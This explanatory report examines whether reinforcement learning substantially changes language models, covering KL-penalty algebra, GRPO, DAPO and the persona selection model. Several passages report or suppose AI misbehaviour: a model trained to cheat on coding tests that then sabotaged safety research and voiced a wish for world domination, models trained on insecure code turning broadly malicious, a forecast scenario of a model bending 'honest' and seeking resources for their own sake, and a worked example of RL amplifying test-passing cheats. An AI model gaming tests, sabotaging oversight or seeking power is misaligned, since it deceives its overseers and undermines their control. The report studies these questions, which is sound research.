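# Growing reinforcement learning compute and the dropped KL penalty: does reinforcement learning still barely move language models?

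## What is the argument that reinforcement learning barely moves a model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. AI companies use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. AI safety researchers disagree about how much RL then changes a model. If it changes the model very little, the finished system keeps the largely human-like dispositions it learned from the text, and what researchers have learned about text predictors still applies to it. Researchers will have to study the finished system afresh if RL changes it substantially.

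This report calls the optimistic answer the small-update argument. It took shape when RL runs were short, the tasks were mostly chat, and a KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point. All three conditions have since changed, though not in every training recipe.

### How developers train a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which is divided into chunks called tokens. The model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeating that step produces a completion (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

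Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Developers run the model over books, web pages, forum threads and code, and repeatedly adjust its parameters to make the token that came next more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a model needs to have learned long multiplication. The model that pretraining produces is called the base model.

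A base model that sees the bare question may answer it or continue with question 2 of the same worksheet, since documents of both kinds exist. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer through more next-token training, on a much smaller set of demonstrations in which a user's question is followed by the sort of answer the developers want.

In RL, the model being trained, called the policy (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), writes its own responses instead of being given the answer text, and receives a score for each. Suppose it attempts 347 × 28 eight times. Two responses reach the right answer, 9,716, and six make a carrying error.

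The source of the scores depends on the kind of RL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they come from a second model trained on people's preferences between responses. That model might well rate a clear, courteous wrong answer above a curt right one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final number with 9,716 and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a coding task, the program runs tests.

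GRPO, a common method for turning these scores into changes in the model, compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The average reward of the eight attempts is 0.25, so in the simplest form of the calculation each of the two correct responses gets +0.75 and each of the six wrong ones gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the problem would have provided no training signal.

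Sebastian Raschka writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that RLVR with GRPO dominated model development in 2025, but that pretraining is still the required foundation. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, get a large amount of RLVR and still get a large amount of the older method, RLHF.

### The premises

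Put as a list, the small-update argument looks like this.

1. A KL penalty anchors the policy. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developers fix a reference model, measure the policy's KL divergence from it, and subtract a multiple of that figure (the multiplier is a coefficient called beta) from the reward. Drifting away costs the policy something, whatever it earns by drifting.
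2. RL is short and small beside pretraining. Nearly all of the computation goes into learning to predict text, and RL is a light finish on top.
3. Rewards carry little information. A worked solution of 200 tokens gives pretraining 200 separate targets. When the policy writes the same solution itself and a program marks it right or wrong, the mark is worth one bit at most, so the eight attempts at 347 × 28 yield no more than eight bits between them.
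4. RL raises the frequency of behaviour already found in pretraining text. An update can strengthen only what the policy actually wrote. If the two correct responses used long multiplication, the policy knew long multiplication from human text beforehand, and training just makes it do the carrying properly more often.
5. The starting point is a known base model. Researchers can study that model directly and treat the finished system as the same thing plus a small correction.

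The conclusion is that pretrained dispositions persist through RL, and that safety evidence about them still applies to the system people use. This evidence covers how the pretrained model behaves, how it represents concepts such as deception, and which characters it tends to imitate.

Different people rely on different premises from the list. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says most plainly that RL used to be a small part of training, but he supports this premise only for the models of 2023, not for those of 2025. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he describes SFT and RLHF as "relatively thin/short stages" that used relatively little compute. He argues that RLVR allows much longer optimisation because its rewards are objective, and that most of the capability progress of 2025 came from laboratories exploiting this.

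A subtler position accepts that a long RL run could change a model a great deal, but holds that the result would still depend on where the model started. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* concerns what the group calls the pre-RL alignment checkpoint, meaning the alignment-relevant properties that a model carries into heavy RL from pretraining, warm-start SFT and mid-training (further next-token training on selected data, between pretraining and the later stages). One idea it illustrates with a toy model is "rich-get-richer dynamics". The multiplication problem shows how something similar could happen. Suppose that three of the eight responses reach 9,716 by long multiplication, one gets there by working out 350 × 28 and subtracting 3 × 28, and four fail. Each correct response earns the same score, but long multiplication is reinforced three times and the other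 method only once, because the policy already favoured long multiplication.

### The persona version

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the fullest recent statement of the optimistic case in *the persona selection model*, though they say they did not invent the idea. In its formal version, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which are the characters, real or fictional, human or machine, whose words it can continue. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, updates this distribution. Each training episode serves as evidence about one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a dialogue with a user. Hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the trained response gain weight, and those that predicted something else lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the content of a conversation can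 bring out different variants of the Assistant. To predict what the AI system will do, one asks what the Assistant would do.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, sums this up by saying that post-training refines and adds detail to the Assistant, roughly within the space of personas that pretraining already made available, without fundamentally changing its nature.

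The theory allows that post-training, including RL, can teach a model something new. For instance, no persona in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model must learn it in post-training. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. They also leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does, which they call the question of exhaustiveness.

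The theory also doesn't imply that a small update is harmless. Anthropic found that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also became misaligned in unrelated ways, sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination. The persona explanation is that someone who cheats is more likely to be subversive or malicious in general, so the training made the model more likely to play a subversive Assistant. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the wider misbehaviour went away. On this account, the model's repertoire of characters persists, but the character it plays can change quickly.

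People can reasonably disagree about how much such results support the theory. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter considered a related experiment, in which other researchers trained models to write insecure code and got similarly broad malice. The commenter objected that a persona theorist could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are merely badly taught, the commenter said, so a model that learned to write it and stayed friendly would also have looked like a success for the theory. Someone replied that, by their estimate, about a sixth of the training examples added an unrequested command that gives every user access to a file, which does not look like ordinary carelessness. The theory also needs only a rise in malice over the original model, however rare malice was there. That seems a good answer for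 this experiment, but it doesn't meet the commenter's broader request for surprising predictions made in advance.

### Post-training as elicitation

Marks and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the claim that a model still relies on personas after RL. Networks that start from random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through RL alone, with no human games to learn from. Any goal-directed behaviour in such a network cannot have come from a human character.

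One of their two answers is what they call post-training as elicitation. Some AI developers hold that a model learns little that is fundamentally new after pretraining, and that the later stages mainly draw out abilities it already had. In their example, a base model has read good and bad code and can write both, but it often writes bad code because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Post-training makes it write good code. They reason that the less a model learns during RL, the more completely its personas should account for what it does.

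They write that it is "very poorly understood" how true this is, and they cite two studies that support opposite conclusions. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, which fits elicitation. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to learn the skill from scratch. Neither result is strong evidence about a frontier model after a long RL run.

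The other answer is that post-training probably reuses the model's ability to simulate characters, however much the model learns. Simulating characters is already a general way of pursuing goals, since a model that can simulate many agents can simulate one more. The tasks of post-training are mostly dialogues that a helpful, knowledgeable person could carry on. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, probably favours reusing existing machinery over building a second set. Marks and colleagues compare this with the forelimbs of vertebrates, where evolution kept adapting the same bones for different uses. The argument would still hold if a developer spent ten times as much on RL, provided that a human-like character could still do the tasks.

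A stricter form of the elicitation view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", holds that a base model implicitly maintains hypotheses about where a text came from, such as what sort of author wrote it. Fine-tuning the model to produce a certain response makes the hypotheses that predicted the response more probable and the rest less probable, much as Bayes' rule would. The fine-tuned model still predicts text, but with revised probabilities for where the text came from. Under a KL penalty, this comparison with Bayesian updating has an exact algebraic form. If the strict view were right, the small-update argument would hardly depend on its other premises.

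Marks and colleagues think this view is somewhat too strong for the evidence, based partly on an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a passage, written in the user's voice, in which a coin flip decided which of two tasks it would get. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, one of the tasks it most prefers, and tails meant writing a script to poison a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The passage stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks and with the sides swapped, the model kept favoring the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

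The coin is part of the user's text, so a plain predictor that had only changed its beliefs about the Assistant's character would have no reason to bias it. Post-training had therefore affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, the mildest of which is that the Assistant's traits leak into all the text the model generates. They also cite work that found internal features specific to post-trained models. The existence of these features counts against the strict view, but in one study they made up under 1% of the features, which if anything supports the loose view.

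They are more guarded about larger training runs than about present models. They write that post-training can probably teach some behaviour from scratch, so scaling it up massively could build goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona. It would also make finished models generally less like their base models. They therefore expect that the elicitation consideration "may weaken over time", although they had not noticed personas becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025. In its companion piece, Anthropic raises the same worry about longer and more intensive post-training, and says it expects the growth to continue.

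*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more critical of the approach. It grants that selecting a persona has worked well so far, but argues that making this the main plan for superintelligent systems, as Anthropic appears to be doing, is probably risky. It also considers the theory an incomplete model even of current AI.

### The opposite picture

A frontier model can also be described the other way around, as an RL system initialised with a text predictor. The training sequence is the same in both descriptions, but a different stage gets the credit. In this one, pretraining supplies the concepts, without which an RL algorithm would act at random and almost never get a reward. RL then contributes a growing share of the system's abilities, and the finished system is the kind that its rewards select for. On this view, there is no particular reason for its mathematics or programming to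 level off at the best human work in the training text. Go programs did not level off at the best human play once they learned from games against themselves.

Karpathy's account of 2025 gives one reason to doubt that reinforcement learning (RL) is only a finishing touch. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy writes that models trained by RL on puzzles with checkable answers, a method called RLVR, "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". He adds that laboratories used compute for RLVR that they had originally meant for pretraining.

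*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of AI development, describes how growing RL compute could change a model's character. A commenter cited it in the LessWrong discussion of the persona selection model, remarking that RL starts to have a significant effect in the scenario as its compute comes to exceed that of pretraining. In the scenario, developers first successfully train a model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training on long tasks then weakens that identity. The model comes to interpret "honest" in a more convenient way. It gathers resources at first to help users, but with repetition it comes to pursue them for their own sake.

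A reply asked whether these goals belonged to the Assistant or to the underlying network. The commenter answered that they were the Assistant's, but that the distinction was breaking down under heavy RL because the model was becoming quite different from a text predictor. The replier then tried restating this view with the forelimb analogy. Something would still descend from the Assistant, as a bat's wing descends from an ancestral limb, but it would resemble no persona in the pretraining text. On that reading, both sides expect RL to reuse the machinery of personas, and they disagree about how far RL can change that machinery before knowledge of human characters stops helping to predict the result.

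Marks and colleagues describe how RL could add a goal without changing any persona. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though no single persona wants it. The mechanism could be very lightweight, so a small update might be enough to add it.

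### How the premises depend on one another

The premises are partly independent, so the conclusion can still hold if one or two of them fail. Without the KL penalty, nothing in the reward keeps the policy near its starting point, but the policy may still not move far if the run is short and each response provides only about one bit of information. If the penalty stays and RL grows to half of all compute, a defender can point out that RL still supplies much less than half of the information, because most of its compute goes into generating long responses that each receive a single score. Even a large update might only make existing behaviour more frequent.

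This last argument, that RL merely amplifies what the model already does, is safest when the run is short or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. GRPO samples its eight responses from the current policy, which is no longer the base model after the first update. A method that the base model would have tried once in a million attempts may appear once in a hundred later in a long run. Reward then makes it more common, and later variations start from it. Each step only amplifies something the policy already did, but a thousand such steps can produce behaviour with no recognisable source in the pretraining text.

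The argument also depends on knowing what the model was like before RL, whereas its other premises concern how far RL moves it. If developers have already trained the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning before RL starts, RL could barely move it and still leave a system far from a plain predictor of human text.

The list also leaves out the step from "the model moved little" to "its dispositions are the same". Developers usually report KL divergence as an average over many prompts. A policy could match its reference model on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and behave quite differently on the last, which may be a request for help with a weapon. Even a gap of 50 nats on that prompt would add only 0.005 nats to the average. Nor does a large move imply that dispositions have changed. A model might learn a lot of new mathematics, and move far by any measure, without becoming any less honest.

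## How tightly did the KL penalty hold a model in place?

The premise that the KL penalty holds a model in place is the easiest part of the small-update argument to check, because a few lines of algebra give the penalty's effect when training reaches its optimum. That effect depends heavily on the penalty's coefficient, beta. At some commonly used values, a one-in-a-million behaviour could become the policy's usual behaviour and the reward gained would still exceed the penalty.

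### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability of the same response, and r(y) for the reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − beta × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same responses. If the policy is a hundred times as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response counts as log 100, or about 4.6 nats, in the average.

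To find the best policy, take the reference distribution, multiply each probability by e^(r(y)/beta), and rescale:

t(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/beta) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = beta × log(t(y)/π₀(y)) + beta × log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(π ‖ t)

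Z doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is t itself. The optimum is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward, and beta sets how strong the reweighting is. Lambert's *Regularization* gives the same derivation for a whole set of prompts.

### The Bayesian reading

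The formula for t has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model as the prior and e^(r(y)/beta) as the evidence, so the optimum is the posterior. Training then approximates that posterior with a neural network, a method statisticians call variational inference.

They contrast this with RL that has no penalty. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy then writes that response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible response. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which maximising reward made the text less fluent or less varied. They also cite a non-RL method that gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution. From these two observations, they argue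 that RLHF owes its success more to the divergence term than to reward maximisation.

This is about the best support premise 1 could have. If two responses earn the same reward, the posterior keeps them in the same proportion as the prior did, which is the algebra behind "fine-tuning = conditioning". A model that wrote long multiplication three times as often as another correct method would keep doing so.

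But a posterior can be far from its prior if the evidence is strong enough, and in this formula beta sets the strength of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings like beta. They also call it preliminary because it doesn't explain a pattern from earlier RLHF experiments, in which reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

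### What a small beta allows

The formula becomes very simple when a program marks each response 1 or 0. Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly with probability q. The reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/beta) and that of every wrong response by e^0, which is 1. The correct responses then have a total weight of e^(1/beta)q and the wrong ones 1 − q, so the success rate at the optimum is

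p = e^(1/beta)q / (1 − q + e^(1/beta)q)

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) derives this formula and several others for 0/1 rewards. Equivalently, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^(1/beta), whatever the starting odds. The values below come from putting two starting rates into the formula.

| Beta | Factor on the odds | Optimum from one in a million | Optimum from one in a thousand |
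|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.003% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.04 takes success from rare to nearly certain. A policy that always succeeds, and otherwise keeps the proportions of the reference model, has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The penalty for this is 1.38 at a beta of 0.1, which is more than the reward of 1 for succeeding, but only 0.55 at a beta of 0.04.

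The KL divergence needed to adopt a behaviour completely grows with the logarithm of how rare that behaviour is in the reference model. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds only 6.9 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds half the time if the reference model succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and with a beta of 0.04, once in 72 billion is enough.

The penalty still implies a bound. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, points out that with a 0/1 reward no output can become more than e^(1/beta) times as probable as it was in the starting model. That would be a serious restriction at a beta of 1, but at 0.04 it allows a factor of 72 billion, which rules out almost nothing of practical concern. In Bayesian terms, a single mark of "correct" counts as evidence of 72 billion to one. The policy can still learn at most one bit from that mark,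 as premise 3 states, but the objective gives it far more weight than one bit would suggest.

People use settings like these in practice. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the open-source training code open-instruct uses a fixed beta of 0.05. So in some recipes, the KL penalty only weakly limited where training could end up, even before anyone removed it.

The same beta also allows different amounts of movement in different models. Dymetman calculates the beta that would give a 90% success rate at the optimum. It is about 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. A model that already starts at 90% needs an infinite beta, because it shouldn't move at all. He suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and work out beta from it. A reader who sees a beta of, say, 0.05 in a technical report can therefore infer little about how far the policy could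 move.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Real runs stop well short of the optimum. A policy that succeeds once in a million attempts, with eight attempts per visit to a problem, would need about 125,000 visits to see one success. Until then, the reward has no success to reinforce, and the policy can improve on that problem only through progress on related ones. The optimum shows how far the penalty would let the policy move, but other things may keep the policy from getting there.

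Bhatnagar compared an actual RL-trained model with the formula, though for images. He tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version that other researchers had trained, with a small KL penalty, to draw what a prompt asks for. At the exact optimum, the odds of a correct image would rise by the same factor for every prompt. Across 398 new prompts, the odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely. Sampling noise could not account for 69% of the variation between prompts, and the gains were larger where the starting model was weaker. The results are little direct evidence about language models, because his setup breaks several of the formula's assumptions (for instance, the training reward was not strictly 0/1), but they do suggest treating the formula as a reference point rather than a forecast.

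In its usual form, GRPO also departs from the formula by dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If a policy succeeds with probability p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than one half, so dividing by it widens the reward gap between a correct and a wrong response from 1 to at least 2. This is like at least halving beta. If everything else worked as in the formula, a beta of 0.1 would then raise a one-in-a-million chance of success above 99%, compared with 2% without the division. Bhatnagar also tried a published result of this kind on his image data, and it fitted worse than the simple constant factor.

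The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so it weighs long and short responses differently from the formula for whole responses. This averaging can make a reported KL look small even when the divergence over a whole response is large. For example, 0.01 nats per token comes to 20 nats over a response of 2,000 tokens.

The worked numbers apply only to rewards of 0 and 1. How far the penalty lets a model move depends on the ratio of reward to beta, and a reward model's scores have no natural unit. If those scores differ by 10 points between a good and a bad response, a beta of 0.4 is as permissive as a beta of 0.04 with pass/fail rewards. We therefore can't tell from beta alone how tightly the penalty held the model in an RLHF run.

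### What the penalty was for

Developers added the KL penalty to RLHF because reward models are flawed, not to preserve a model's character. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is always a proxy for what people prefer, and that a policy trained against it can find inputs it scores wrongly. When this goes badly wrong in a run, Lambert writes, the model may repeat text, suddenly switch languages, use too many special characters, or produce mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches a wildly incorrect answer.

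The penalty works well against gibberish because gibberish is improbable at every token. Suppose a nonsense string of 100 tokens gets a high score, and the reference model gives each token a probability of one in 100,000. A policy that wrote this string every time would have a KL divergence of about 1,150 nats from the reference model. Even at a beta of 0.04, the penalty subtracts 46 points of reward.

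A change in behavior, such as complying instead of refusing, can incur a much smaller penalty. If the reference model refuses a prompt 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise complies in ordinary prose, a policy that always complies in the same way is only 6.9 nats away, which gives a penalty of 0.28 at the same beta. So a KL penalty can strongly discourage disfluent text but only weakly discourage a rare but fluent choice. The small-update argument requires it to strongly discourage such choices.

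Some early RLHF held the model more tightly by setting a target KL. Lambert recounts that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, from 2019, used a controller that raised beta by up to 2% per step when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it by up to the same amount when it was below. This fixes how far the policy moves, while a constant beta fixes only the penalty per nat, so the policy can keep moving as long as the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty. Even a fixed KL leaves the model some room to change. By Dymetman's formula for the KL needed to reach a given success rate, 5 nats on one prompt are enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to about 41%.

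Practitioners later went back to a small constant beta or, in many reasoning recipes, dropped the penalty entirely. Lambert explains that verifiable rewards are much less prone to this kind of exploitation than reward models are. That is a sensible reason to relax a safeguard against bad reward models, but it doesn't address whether the penalty was also preventing other changes to the model.

### What the penalty never bounded

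The KL penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so if a developer trains on mathematics problems, it compares the policy with its reference model only on mathematics problems. The same parameters also produce the model's replies to other prompts, such as a request for medical advice or an order to delete a backup, and those replies could change without increasing the penalty. A policy that has barely moved on its training prompts has probably not changed greatly on others, but this is an empirical expectation about neural networks, and the objective does not guarantee it.

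The penalty also does little to control which responses become more likely. Suppose that, on a hard coding task, the reference model writes a real solution once in a billion attempts and a cheat that merely satisfies the tests once in a million. Both pass, so the reweighting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. At a beta of 0.04, the optimal policy passes nearly every time, and about 99.9% of its passes are cheats, the same proportion as in the reference model. The Bayesian reading still holds, even though the model now cheats on nearly every attempt.

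That example assumes the policy reaches the exact optimum. Dymetman argues that real models often can't, and that how they fall short matters. As beta shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their old proportions. A network may be unable to represent this distribution, because it would have to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the text could branch. Repeating a single correct answer is easier. When beta is small, the objective gives a lot of weight to the last few points of accuracy and almost none to the proportions, so the policy may settle on a handful of correct answers.

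The earlier multiplication problem shows how little incentive the penalty gives a model to keep using its methods in the same proportions. Long multiplication made up three quarters of the correct responses, and the shortcut through 350 × 28 made up the rest. A policy that used only the shortcut would be log 4, or 1.4 nats, further from the reference model than one that kept the mixture. At a beta of 0.04, the extra penalty would be 0.055, so dropping long multiplication altogether would improve the objective if it raised accuracy by six percentage points.

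Dymetman demonstrates the collapse in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. He lets each token depend only on the one before it, which means the policy cannot represent the filtered model. At a beta of 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on three sequences, each a single token repeated. The filtered model would give about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At a beta of 0.1, the policy puts 97% on just one of the repeated-token sequences.

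Other policies within the same restriction stayed far closer to the filtered model, although the one he describes in most detail was correct only about 39% of the time. Optimizing the objective favored the more accurate and more repetitive policies instead. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and a toy model with 27 possible outputs can't establish how often this happens in a large network. It does show that a KL penalty doesn't ensure that the policy keeps the variety of its reference model.

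### How training code estimates the penalty

Developers can't calculate the KL divergence exactly because that would mean summing over every possible response, so they estimate it from responses the policy has just generated. The code runs each response through the policy and the reference model and compares the probabilities they give to each token.

Two estimators of the KL divergence are common. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The first estimator, k1, is −log ρ, and the second, k3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. For the first token, k1 is 0.69 and k3 is 0.19. For the second, k1 is −0.41 and k3 is 0.09. Both estimators average 0.14, the true KL divergence. k3 is attractive because it varies less from sample to sample and is never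 negative.

The code must also either subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, as RLHF systems traditionally did, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods aren't equivalent. When the policy's parameters change, the average KL changes both because the policy produces different responses and because the estimate for each response changes. Putting the estimate in the reward captures the first effect, and putting it in the loss captures the second.

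For k1, the second effect averages to zero, so adding k1 to the loss applies no penalty on average, whatever beta is, and only adds noise. Putting k1 in the reward instead gives the correct gradient.

GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which penalises a different quantity from the one intended. For each token, its gradient is that of the KL divergence in the other direction, which averages over what the reference model would write. This version strongly penalises abandoning the reference model's usual answers, but adds almost no extra penalty for making a rare answer common. At the optimum for a one-token answer with a beta of 0.1, a correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a million ends up at about 90%, whereas the intended penalty would have held it to 2%. Longer responses are harder to analyse, but this result is evidence against reading the beta in a GRPO recipe as a limit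 on novelty.

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each run used its starting model as the reference. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several settings. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every beta. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and in both cases a lower beta gave higher scores.

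k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss, the other stable option. At a beta of 0.05, the Qwen model's scores with k1 in the reward averaged 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. The Llama model gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (under 4%). The models were small and the runs fairly short, and the scores measure ability, so we can't tell from them whether a correct penalty also preserves dispositions better.

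The researchers also trained models on responses written by slightly older versions of the policy, as large training systems often do to save time. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss steadied them. In one set of experiments, they did so with a beta of only 0.005. At the optimum of the intended objective, a beta that small would let the odds of success grow by a factor of e^200, which is effectively no limit, but the penalty still affected the path that training took.

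## Which recipes dropped the KL penalty, and why?

The best-known recipe without a KL penalty is DAPO, which ByteDance published with Tsinghua University and others in March 2025. Some researchers have followed it, but others have kept the penalty. DeepSeek used one when training R1 and the later V3.2, and a trillion-parameter training project in 2026 started with a penalty and dropped it partway through.

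The recipes that kept the penalty support premise 1 of the small-update argument less than they might seem to, because their developers reported very small coefficients and some repeatedly replaced the reference model during training.

### What DAPO changed

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) briefly justify removing the penalty in *DAPO*. They write that RLHF aims to align a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, whereas a model learning to write long chains of thought can diverge a great deal from the initial model, "thus this restriction is not necessary". This is a reason to think the penalty gets in the way. It assumes that divergence is acceptable, which is sensible if the goal is a high score in competition mathematics, but it leaves open whether the model loses anything worth keeping.

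The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They tested the model on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school competition. Their first attempt, with ordinary GRPO, scored 30%, below the 47% DeepSeek had reached by RL on the same base model. Four changes to GRPO raised the score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

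One change was to the clipping rule, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to the policy that generated the sample. Under the usual 20% limit, raising a token's probability from 0.01 improves the training objective only up to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Rare tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, and the team saw the policy's responses to a problem become nearly identical early in training. They raised the upper limit to 28% so that the probabilities of rare tokens could rise faster. They left the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero and narrow the range of responses.

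GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all 16 responses to it earn the same reward. This happens more often as the policy improves, because it solves more problems on all 16 attempts. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these problems and keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has both correct and wrong responses.

DAPO's token-level loss gives every token in the batch the same weight. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response first and then over the responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token response. As a result, GRPO reinforces good reasoning in long responses too weakly, and also penalizes repetition and gibberish in them too weakly.

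The last change, overlong reward shaping, concerns responses that hit the length limit. The limit may cut off sound reasoning, and penalizing such a response as wrong adds noise. The team first ignored these responses, then introduced a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

Yu and colleagues added these changes in steps and reported the score after each one. Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. The token-level loss added one point and also made training steadier. Removing the KL penalty wasn't one of the steps, so the results don't show how much, if any, of the 20-point gain came from removing it. The comparison with DeepSeek's model doesn't isolate the penalty's effect either, because the recipes differ in several other ways. The final three-point lead is also only about one AIME problem.

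### Did the policy actually diverge?

Yu and colleagues state that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial model, but they don't report the KL divergence between the two. They tracked response length, reward, the average probability of the generated tokens, and entropy, which measures how spread out a policy's choices are. A policy's choices can change completely while its entropy stays the same. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has the same entropy as one that lands tails 90% of the time, but the KL divergence between them is about 1.8 nats. The team could have measured the policy's distance from the initial model just by running some of the trained policy's responses through the initial model and comparing the probabilities.

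The higher AIME score can't replace this measurement, because a large gain in accuracy can require only a small KL divergence. By Dymetman's formula, a policy can go from solving a problem 1% of the time to solving it 50% of the time with a divergence of only 1.6 nats, if the relative probabilities among its correct responses and among its incorrect responses stay the same. DAPO's policy probably moved much further than that, since its responses also became longer and changed in style, but the DAPO report doesn't give the KL divergence.

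The most direct evidence is two excerpts in which the policy stops and reconsiders its approach. Yu and colleagues write that the policy hardly ever checked or reflected on previous steps early in training but distinctly did so later, which they describe as the appearance of "entirely new modes of reasoning". But two excerpts can't show whether the behaviour was new or was rare at first and became common, and only a new behaviour would contradict the premise that RL amplifies what the base model could already do.

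They also found that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, which they interpreted as overfitting. A policy can therefore change without the change being useful. It would have been interesting to see whether a KL penalty reduced the effect.

### Other reasons to remove it

A more substantial reason is that the penalty guards against a flawed reward model, and recipes that check answers with a program don't use a reward model for this. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper about RL on tasks that lack exact answers, describes the rewards from exact checking as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Yu and colleagues chose a rule-based reward for a similar reason, but they didn't use it to justify removing the penalty.

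Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation. The penalty requires developers to store a second set of parameters, for the reference model, and to run every response through that model. At two bytes per parameter, the reference copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which would fill about 14 of Nvidia's H200 processors. Developers can reduce the use of processor memory by moving the copy to slower memory between uses, but they can't avoid the extra pass.

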